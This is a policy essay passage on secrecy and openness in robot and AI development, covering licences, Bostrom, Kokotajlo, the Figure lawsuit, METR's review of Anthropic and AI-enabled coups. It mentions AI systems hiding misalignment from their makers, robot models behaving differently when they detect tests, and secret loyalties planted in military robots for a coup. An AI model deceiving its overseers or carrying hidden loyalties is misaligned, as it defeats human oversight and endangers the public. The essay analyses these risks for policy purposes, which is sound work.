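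The last part is red lines, uses that the field agrees to rule out. Righetti and Boulanin consider the 2022 pledge against weaponised robots a very narrow start. They expect agreement to be hard, noting that states have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and are still widely divided. In the meantime, individual laboratories could write their own limits into their licences. They could then cut off users who break those limits, refuse them updates or sue them.

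The easiest parts of this plan are probably the least effective. A university can add a lecture next term, but that won't stop a militia from downloading a model. Screening and gating might, but they require rival journals, societies and websites to agree on what is dangerous. The plan also relies heavily on academic bodies, while Runway, Xiaomi and NVIDIA can release models without a journal's permission. The websites that host the files are best placed to control access, but Hugging Face, one of the largest, thinks that restricting research mostly handicaps the people trying to study the problem.

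### Where limits on release fail

Praxis-1 runs on a high-end graphics card or on a computer inside the robot. Once people have copied the weights, Runway can't recall them, and cutting off updates won't stop misuse, because the copies work without them. The decision to publish is therefore permanent, even though the danger can grow. A model that controls humanoids may deserve a low severity score when there are only tens of thousands of them, but the same file could do far more damage if there are millions in ten years. Old models do become obsolete, which reduces the danger if the better models that replace them are harder to get.

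Licences restrain only people who care about the law. A university or a company with customers and assets will usually obey a ban on weapons, but a terrorist group won't. Many open releases use licences with no list of forbidden uses, such as the Apache 2.0 licence that Runway chose. Open Robotics said in 2022 that its pledge against weaponising robots put into writing a policy it had held since it was founded, yet ROS-M, a military offshoot of its software, supports the development of autonomous military robots.

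Limits on access could also give laboratories, companies and governments an excuse to close their research in the name of safety, a worry Righetti and Boulanin share. A company that picks its own "trusted" testers can turn away a competitor or a critic without having to explain. They propose that the research community write clear rules together. Such rules would work better if gatekeepers also had to publish their reasons and let an outsider hear appeals. Even honest gatekeepers will tend to favour famous institutions, though, because it is hard to tell a gifted student with no university affiliation from the people the limits are meant to keep out.

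These are reasons to keep the restricted category small. It should include software for coordinating armed swarms but not a better method for climbing stairs. General robot models are the hardest to classify. The same weights might control a robot that folds towels or one that carries explosives, so whoever controls access learns little from examining the model and has to judge the applicant instead.

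## Secret development, for and against

A developer who can't tell honest applicants from dangerous ones could share nothing. Few people would object to keeping a motor design private, since companies in every industry do the same. Secret development means hiding what a robot can do or how often it injures people, and it needs a better defence than common practice.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy keeps dangerous methods from people who would misuse them. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer who waits can still publish later, so when a developer isn't sure that a release is safe, waiting is usually the less harmful mistake. Methods are even harder to contain than files, because anyone who understands a method can explain it to someone else. A laboratory that found an easy way to coordinate hundreds of armed robots might reasonably decide not to share it, even through gated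 access.

Secrecy may also slow rivals. Competitors who don't know which approach worked have to spend money on the ones that didn't. Even an announcement without technical details helps them, because a video of a robot dressing a patient shows that the problem is solvable and worth funding. If the leading developer is careful and its rivals aren't, a longer lead gives it more time to test its robots.

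The most common motive for secrecy is probably money. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure has signed a computing deal that starts at $3.5 billion. It also expects to spend about $1 billion in a year on recording people at work. Investors would be less willing to pay for this if a competitor could download the result. Competitors could also learn from the hardware, since anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart. In September 2026 Figure melted down most of its outdated Figure 02 robots in a Finnish steel mill to protect the details of their design.

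These are good reasons to withhold weights, code and designs, but much weaker reasons to withhold accident records. A criminal gains nothing from knowing that a robot sometimes drops a kettle, and a rival gains very little. The main exception is a record that reveals a security flaw the maker hasn't yet fixed.

### Bostrom on kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the kinds of information an AI developer can share and asks how sharing each kind affects two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

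Most of Bostrom's worries about openness come from its effect on competition. Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work, but one whose rivals are a month behind has to choose between safety and winning. The same choice arises if a safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. When everyone has the same algorithms, leads shrink and more developers come close to the front, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

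| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Others can use the latest techniques at once | A closer race, with less room to pause |
| Science | Faster progress and less duplicated work | The same as for source code |
| Data | Developers with little data can take part | Competitors who already share algorithms become more alike |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders find faults, and everyone can use the remedies | Small, unless it exposes other technical work |
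| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up |
| Goals and plans | More trust, and an advantage for projects with widely shared goals | Small |

Bostrom clearly favours openness about safety techniques and goals. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities but leans towards it, because wider foresight probably does more good than harm. He welcomes shared code and science in the near term but worries about sharing them near the arrival of very advanced AI. He does not assess data separately, so the table's entry for data is based on his general argument about competition.

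Outsiders may help safety work more than other work, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. Everyone can see when a robot fails to fold a towel, but a robot that will crush somebody's hand next year may look the same as one that won't.

Bostrom accepts the argument that companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the profits from it, but they have other reasons to invest. Rivals need time to copy an idea, so its inventor gets a head start anyway. A company can also give away its software and earn money from something that goes with it, as NVIDIA does with chips. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom concludes that a rule requiring more openness could either speed up progress or slow it down.

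Openness helps with the political problem by making it less likely that one developer will capture all the benefits. Who gains instead depends on what is scarce. If only one last idea is missing, a small group that reads everyone else's work might find it. If hardware is scarce, freely available algorithms give more influence to those who already have money. Hardware is probably the constraint for general-purpose robots, so publishing robot models would help existing manufacturers at least as much as anyone else.

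Code that a developer publishes today will have spread widely anyway by the time advanced AI arrives, so publishing it now may do little harm later. A developer could therefore publish its work at first and stop when the danger grows. Physical Intelligence has already done something similar, for commercial or other reasons. But as Bostrom points out, a developer who can stop at any time hasn't really promised to share anything.

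The race is also less extreme in robotics than in Bostrom's main scenario, where the first superintelligent AI might decide the future. A company that comes second with a care robot loses sales. Companies may still skip tests to be first, but a regulator can order a recall.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, summarises Bostrom's view as distinguishing technical from strategic information, and suggests dividing technical information further. Papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. A developer could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that the public could judge the objective without being able to run the system.

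That last idea doesn't work well for today's robots. Models such as π0.7 learn by imitating recordings, so their formal objective is only to predict the recorded movements. Publishing that objective would reveal almost nothing about how the robot will behave around a child. A maker would do better to publish the limits on the robot's force, the tasks it should refuse and the results of tests that check both.

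### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nine laboratories keep a dangerous method secret, the tenth can publish it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group effectively decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

Suppose ten groups discover the same method, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. In general, for *n* groups with an error rate of *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty groups it rises to 88%. To bring it down to 10% with ten groups, each group's error rate would have to be about 1%.

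Each of these groups is right nine times out of ten, so none is reckless. The result depends on the groups judging independently. If they rely on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of a bad release falls towards the 10% for a single group.

A group can reduce the danger by asking the others before it publishes. If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would drop to about one in 7,000. Giving every group a veto would block too many harmless methods. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless method dangerous, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

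This gives some support to secrecy, because a researcher who learns that several others have withheld the same result has a good reason to withhold it too. But complete secrecy makes the remedy impossible, because groups can't consult one another if they don't know who else has the method.

The same arithmetic applies when companies decide whether a robot is safe enough to sell. If ten companies test similar home robots in private, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, at least one of them will probably sell a dangerous robot. If a company published its tests, the others might notice a fault it had missed.

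### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimates that AI companies typically have a new ability for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer, while they use it to build still more powerful systems, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop.

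During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Few outside experts would be involved, because bringing them in would risk leaks. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists could use calculations to address their question, but nobody can yet calculate what goals an AI will acquire in training, and a badly aligned AI might also hide the problem from its makers.

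If the small group is lucky and the AI does what they want, they will hold more power than anyone has before. They might use it to take over the government, but Kokotajlo is also concerned about smaller temptations. People who took reckless risks while developing the AI might fear prosecution if they gave up control, and could ask their AI how to avoid being prosecuted.

Kokotajlo used to believe the opposite, that openness would start a race and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. Three things changed this view. Companies now seem to be racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement wouldn't speed them up much. There are also options between publishing the weights and hiding everything. And Kokotajlo had underestimated how far power might concentrate, and how strongly even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

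Secrecy also tends to keep information from legislators and the public without keeping it from rival governments. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project even if the American public is not told.

That part of the argument depends heavily on one example. People hear about the secrets that leaked and not those that governments kept, so a famous leak can't show how often secrecy fails. A rival may also know that a project exists without knowing which methods worked. But Kokotajlo's proposal would leave the most useful information protected, so it doesn't require rivals to know everything.

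The proposal is that the public should know what the newest systems can do and be able to criticise the people in charge of them. Scientists should be able to study the models and read the safety case, which is the developer's argument, with evidence, that a system won't cause a disaster. The weights should stay out of the hands of terrorists. In practice Kokotajlo would have companies:

- promise publicly not to train AGI in secret
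- publish their best internal results once their models reach agreed scores
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- keep an up-to-date safety case online and let employees criticise it without getting permission

Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety work. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics. Kokotajlo admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and is less sure of these particular policies than of the argument behind them.

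A company could break such a promise without anyone outside noticing. Employees are the most likely to know, so their freedom to speak may matter more than the published scores.

### Which premises carry over to robots

Kokotajlo's argument is about software, which fits inside a data centre. A large fleet of robots needs factories, suppliers and repair depots, all of which employ people who may talk. Brett Adcock, who runs Figure, says the company has well over a thousand robots on its campus and that its factory could build about 40,000 a year at full rate, according to Modern Robotics. Nobody could hide production on that scale for long, but outsiders could still miscount it. Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two, even though those companies wanted people to know about their sales.

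Training also makes robots hard to develop in secret. Kokotajlo notes that an AGI would be hard to conceal if it had to learn from millions of interactions with customers. Robots come much closer to meeting this condition than chatbots do. A developer who wants to know whether a robot can cope with unfamiliar kitchens eventually has to take it into some, as Figure did when it rented 30 homes.

A developer can hide a robot's abilities more easily than the robot itself. A company could train a much better model in private and then install it in robots that its customers already own. The public would know about the robots, but almost nobody would know what they could do until the update. A developer of general language models could even have a model that was excellent at controlling robots without owning any robots. So the premise that a developer can keep the work secret is mostly false for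 fleets but true for the models that run them.

The premise that too few people check safety applies almost completely to robots, but Kokotajlo's remedy works less well for them. Ten thousand researchers can question a chatbot from their desks, but they can't find out that way whether a robot will drop a patient. Alt and colleagues point out that realistic physical tests are expensive, and they expect advanced robot models to detect simulated tests and perhaps behave differently in them. Outsiders would need robots to test, or at least full records of the company's own tests. Customers would eventually discover faults that the maker had missed or hidden, but only by getting hurt.

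The premise about power is weaker for now, because a few dozen people might be able to run a secret AGI project, but building a secret robot army would take thousands. Needing that many people would be less of a safeguard if robots took over the assembly work. It is also no safeguard against a company that openly builds an enormous fleet, and whether such a fleet could help someone carry out a coup has little to do with secrecy.

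The last premise, that foreign rivals will find out anyway, is strong for hardware. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so an American maker that hides its motors from China is mostly hiding them from companies that are ahead of it. The premise is weaker for software, because a rival can watch what a hosted model does but can't see how its developer trained it.

Kokotajlo's compromise therefore suits robots fairly well. Buyers would soon reveal what a robot can do, so its maker loses little by disclosing it first, but training methods and weights are worth protecting. Publishing safety evidence would bring the greatest benefit, because buyers have the most to lose without it and rivals can learn the least from it.

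### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in northern California on November 21, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also alleges that the company rejected several of his warnings and his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

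The best-known allegation is that Gruendel told executives the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint states that Figure 02 produced more than enough force to do so during testing. Gruendel's claim that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after showing it to investors, reported by Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*, bears more directly on secrecy. If that claim is true, investors believed in precautions that the company no longer intended to take.

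Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the allegations in court. In December 2026, more than a year after the lawsuit began, Modern Robotics reported in a profile of Adcock that no court had tested any of the claims at trial.

The allegation about skulls is less informative than it sounds, because any robot that can lift an adult out of bed is strong enough to injure one. Buyers need to know whether the controls keep the force low near people, how often those controls fail, and what the robot does when they fail. If Figure published this information, it would help settle whether Gruendel's warnings were justified, and a competitor could learn little from it about building a better robot.

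Figure publishes some unflattering results, such as the 44% failure rate in its trial in rented homes. But a failure rate alone doesn't show whether a robot left a towel on the floor or nearly fell on someone. Modern Robotics reports that Figure has released few numbers from its deployments and that no independent group has tested its home demonstrations.

The case is one side's account of a workplace dispute, so it can't establish that Figure hid a dangerous robot. It does show that when a company keeps its safety evidence private, the public may hear of such concerns only after someone loses a job and goes to court. Employees who still have their jobs have much more to lose by speaking, which is why Kokotajlo wants companies to let them speak without asking permission.

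### What Anthropic redacted

A company could instead let an outsider inspect its private evidence and report the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inspected Anthropic's evidence in this way for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment covered AI models in general, not robots, but a robot maker could invite an inspector on similar terms.

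METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

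Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI companies move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

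Anthropic's reason applies Bostrom's argument about races, and it may well be sincere, since competitors would want to know how a leading company gets more research out of its AI. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction slows a race or spares the company embarrassment. METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

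An earlier document shows why an inspector can still be useful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

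The public statement was true, but it hid how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR would have had less basis for questioning the company's account.

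An earlier Anthropic report of this kind also depended on hidden evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report, from February 2026, relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

A robot maker would have less excuse for redactions on this scale. An inspector at Figure could examine force tests, records of injuries and near misses, and video of failed trials, and very little of that would help a competitor build a better robot. But the company would still not have to invite an inspector. METR got in because Anthropic agreed, and a company with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to refuse.

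### Selective publication

Robot safety researchers face similar choices about their own results. Alt and colleagues concede that methods for evaluating, monitoring and aligning robots can also make robots more capable. They argue that a good research agenda and a "selective publication strategy" can still advance safety faster than other kinds of technology. They don't explain what they would withhold or who would decide.

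Some results are easy to justify publishing. A test that measures how hard a robot grips when a child tries to pull away helps every maker and is of almost no use to a criminal. Other results can also be misused. A method for predicting where a person's arm will move next lets a robot avoid the arm, but it also lets a robot catch it. A laboratory could publish evidence that its method prevents collisions and keep the method itself private, but then other makers couldn't use it.

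Alt and colleagues plan to work directly with robot companies, which is a partial solution because they could give a sensitive method to the makers who need it without giving it to everyone. But a small maker or a university might never hear of it, and nobody outside the arrangement could check that it worked. The laboratory would also depend on the companies for access to their robots, so it might hesitate to publish a damaging result about one of them. METR's terms would help, because the laboratory could let a company remove trade secrets from a report but insist on the right to disclose the removals.

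Some safety methods carry little of this risk because they make a robot less capable. Alt and colleagues cite a benchmark called IS-Bench, on which requiring models to reason about safety before acting made them safer but substantially worse at their tasks. A laboratory can publish a method like that with few worries about misuse. Getting companies to adopt it is harder, since a robot that uses it will lose sales to one that doesn't. Publishing both robots' safety scores would at least show buyers how much safer the slower or clumsier one is.

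## Would such robots let a few people rule without consent?

A robot with excellent safety scores could still carry out a dictator's orders. The main argument for a halt is that rulers need soldiers and workers, who can refuse orders, but robots could replace both and would refuse only if someone built them to. Nobody has governed a country with robots, so the evidence must come from past coups, factory robots, drones and a few prototypes.

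### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, refused to storm the parliament building where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army cleared the streets anyway. A refusal achieves little if the ruler can quickly replace whoever refuses, and robots would give rulers a very large number of replacements.

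To take over a country, plotters need guns, but they also need the rest of the armed forces to join them or at least stay in barracks. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other insiders, of which 227 succeeded. Governments that face an uprising also depend on the loyalty of their soldiers and police. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. It attributes the difference partly to soldiers and police changing sides more readily when the crowd isn't shooting at them. It is hard to say how many governments fell because of such defections, since soldiers also desert a government they already expect to lose.

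Robots would also make plots easier to keep secret. Suppose everyone who knows about a planned coup has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) with ten people in the plot and about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) with a thousand. Real plotters do better than this because they pick loyal units and tell most soldiers nothing until the last moment. But if automation cuts the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few, as Alt and colleagues fear, plotters face a much lower risk of exposure.

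The most developed account of such a plot is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research institute Forethought published in April 2025. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power:

- A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leader of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass their security tests and later take part in a coup.
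- A few people keep for themselves an AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

General-purpose robots would help most with the first, because an AI model without a body can do a civil servant's paperwork but can't guard a prison. The account is based on reasoning about future systems and assumes AI that surpasses top experts. A robot guard wouldn't need to be nearly that capable, so the danger from robots could come before the rest of the scenario, or without it.

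Makers could also build robots to refuse unlawful orders. Human soldiers often obey such orders because they fear punishment, but a robot trained never to fire on an unarmed crowd would have no such fear. An army of these robots might be harder to misuse than a human one. However, robots running the same model would all decide the same way, unlike soldiers, who decide individually, and anyone who can retrain the model can change every robot that uses it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, a plotter would at least have to corrupt more than one model.

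### Robots, jobs and wages

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known estimate of how robots affect workers, compared areas of the United States by how exposed their industries were to industrial robots after 1990. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

Germany has far more robots per worker, but they caused no overall loss of jobs. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, roughly 275,000 in total, but new service jobs made up for them. Workers in the affected factories were more likely than others to stay with their employer, but in exchange they accepted lower wages. Output per worker rose while average wages did not, so labour's share of national income fell.

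For the argument about power, the German result may be more worrying, because the workers kept their jobs but lost some of their ability to bargain, a loss that unemployment figures don't measure. Still, the effect was small, and German workers kept their unions and their votes. Robots seem to have increased the number of staff in Japan's nursing homes.

All of this evidence comes from specialised machines, which left displaced workers other jobs to go to, so it probably understates the effect of general-purpose robots, though nobody knows by how much. If the American estimate held at ten extra robots per thousand workers, employment would fall by two percentage points and wages by about 4%. The argument concerns places with, say, 500 general-purpose robots per thousand workers, and nobody has data on such a place.

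A population might keep its rights even if nobody needed its work. Oil states are a rough test, since oil revenue makes their governments less dependent on taxing what their citizens produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. That is some reason to think strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' work less, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and nurses.

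The reverse case is also a problem for the argument, because slave owners needed their slaves and gave them no rights. People who are needed have something to withhold, but this does them little good unless they can organise. Robots could make organising harder too. Alt and colleagues expect AI that acts in the physical world to bring large-scale surveillance, and a government with machines in every workplace might learn of a strike before it started.

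### Humanoid soldiers

Foundation, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, is probably the best-known company trying to build humanoids for war. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has said that many wars would end before they started if the American military could show that it had 100,000 working robots. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports this remark and Pathak's statement that the company had rolled out around ten robots by September 2026.

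The company's robots were not ready to fight. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?*, which draws on BBC reporting, described its Phantom MK-1 in June as having no battery, no weatherproofing and hands too weak to fire a weapon. It couldn't get up after a fall. In July, a visitor watched it try to load mortar shells, and it hadn't finished after 15 minutes, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the technology is a decade or more behind the market's expectations. That may be too pessimistic, given how quickly robots' benchmark scores have risen since the summer, but a robot can do well on those benchmarks without being tested in mud.

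In November, Foundation presented a second model, the MK-2, which it says can carry 91 kilograms, withstand rain and dust, and learn an operation from as few as 60 demonstrations. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports these claims and adds that initial production should begin in early 2027. The company says that its defence work is currently about logistics, that a person must make the final decision to use force, and that it might build armed versions if the American military asked for them.

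The size of Foundation's Pentagon business is in dispute. In April, Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported a $24 million deal, and The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* described research contracts to test humanoids for breaching enemy positions. But Focal News, a small local outlet, found no $24 million contract with Foundation in federal spending records. It found four contracts worth $3.22 million, all held by a subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that an earlier NBC Bay Area review of federal data found at least $18 million. The two reviews may have counted different things, because Boardwalk's research partner has its own contract. Even $24 million would buy only about 1,200 robots at the price Foundation hopes to reach, just under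 $20,000 each, and that is a tiny force compared with an army.

The Ukrainian trials are even more doubtful. Foundation said it had sent two robots to Ukraine in February for supply runs and reconnaissance, and many outlets repeated this. A journalist who travelled with the team told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, said no demonstration had taken place. Michael LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Pathak maintains that the robots have moved large objects in Ukraine. Without Ukrainian records, these claims aren't good evidence that a humanoid has done useful work near a front line.

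If any company succeeds, it may not be Foundation. It missed payroll on October 30, and LeBlanc has since sued it, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).

One of Foundation's smaller plans is more relevant to the argument about power than anything in Ukraine. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, writes that the company has been talking to the US Department of Homeland Security about using humanoid robots to patrol the Mexican border. A robot can police unarmed people without being able to survive artillery, as long as it can walk, see, block a doorway and hold on to someone's arm. A good household robot would already have most of those skills.

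### Robots that build robots

The argument applies only to a very large fleet, because ten thousand robots can't replace a national workforce. Growing from 100,000 robots to 10 million, a hundredfold increase, takes about 6.6 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time from 100,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|
| One year | 6.6 years |
| Six months | 3.3 years |
| Three months | 20 months |
| One week | Under 7 weeks |

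The weekly doubling in the last row is less arbitrary than it looks. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for it as part of an "industrial explosion", in which machines build the machines that expand industry. The explosion has three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without them, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The most extreme growth rates belong to the later phases, and nobody has built anything close to the atom-by-atom factories.

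A simple model shows what determines the rate. Let *H* be the hours of robot labour that go into one new robot, including all its parts. Let *h* be the hours a robot works each month, and *f* the share of the fleet that builds robots. If labour is the only limit, the doubling time in months is:

T = (ln 2 × H) / (f × h)

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of robot labor to build, and each robot works 500 hours a month. If the whole fleet builds robots, it doubles in about six weeks. If nine in ten robots grow food or guard buildings instead, doubling takes about 14 months. A ruler therefore has to choose, at least for a while, between using the robots for other work and building more of them.

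Labour is only one of the limits on how fast robot production can grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the others, assuming that ordinary people still run the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Until the new factories open, output can't grow much faster than it already does.

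The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's model uses six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making computer chips does, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

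They then imagine that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. In that case, they think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime precedents support something like this. American fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, although the government had to redirect whole industries to do it.

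Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting suppliers' staff. All of these people could strike, leak or quit. Robots might eventually do their jobs, and Denain and Rivière expect that to speed up production, but only after the first few waves. So anyone who wants millions of robots needs the help of many people in the early years, when the robots' purpose may still look harmless.

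Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. They might have an advantage because a government that can seize land and ignore objections to a mine or a power station will face fewer delays. Once robots do most of the labour, the need for permission may be one of the main things slowing everyone else down.

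### Drones, and people who already have power

Critics of the argument often say that drones and purpose-built military robots are the real danger, and present numbers give them a strong case. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, roughly a thousand for every humanoid. Ukrainian ground robots, mostly simple vehicles, carried out a record 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). Ukraine says that Russian soldiers have surrendered to such machines, but according to 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*, it is unclear whether using them in place of infantry would change the war of attrition.

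The simple machines are also cheaper. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told The Next Web that Ukraine has shown the value of adapting quickly and manufacturing cheaply, which is the opposite of building an expensive copy of a human body. "You just make an auto turret," said a former Marine who watched the mortar demonstration.

The critics are probably right about combat, and they may be right about frightening crowds. A dictator with drones, cameras and a few thousand loyal police could need far fewer soldiers than today's dictators do, but would still need workers. Someone worried only about coups should therefore spend more effort on military AI, while someone worried about a permanent loss of influence has more reason to care about robots that do ordinary work, such as folding towels.

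The factory estimates support another objection, that anyone able to build such a fleet must already be powerful. Forethought's researchers largely agree about who might seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects.

But even powerful people face limits. A president has to win elections and rely on officials who may ignore an illegal order. The head of a robot company needs customers, answers to regulators, and has employees who can walk out. Robots could free either of them from some of these limits. The objection is stronger for existing dictatorships, where a small elite already rules without robots. There, robots would mainly make the regime harder to overthrow, because a robot unit sent to clear protesters from a square would have no soldiers who might refuse.

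### Evidence that would change the odds

Several of these disagreements are about things people could measure. The most useful number for the argument about soldiers is how many humans a robot unit needs, including remote operators, mechanics and suppliers. An owner whose hundred police robots need two hundred human staff still depends on people. The argument would look much stronger if a force using robots patrolled a town for months with a tenth of its former staff.

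Production needs a similar count, and manufacturers could provide it by reporting how many hours of human labour go into each robot, including its parts. If that figure stays high while output grows, robots aren't yet reproducing in a politically important sense, because production still depends on workers who could stop it by walking out. A fall of 90% within a few years would be a warning that those workers were disappearing.

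To measure the effect on jobs, economists could repeat the American and German studies in the first places to adopt general-purpose robots widely. If the argument for a halt is right, displaced workers will struggle to find other physical work, and pay will fall in many unrelated occupations at once. If new jobs elsewhere make up for the lost ones, as they did in Germany, the robots are having the same effect as earlier machines. Employment alone would be a poor guide, so the studies should also track labour's share of income and whether strikes still win concessions.

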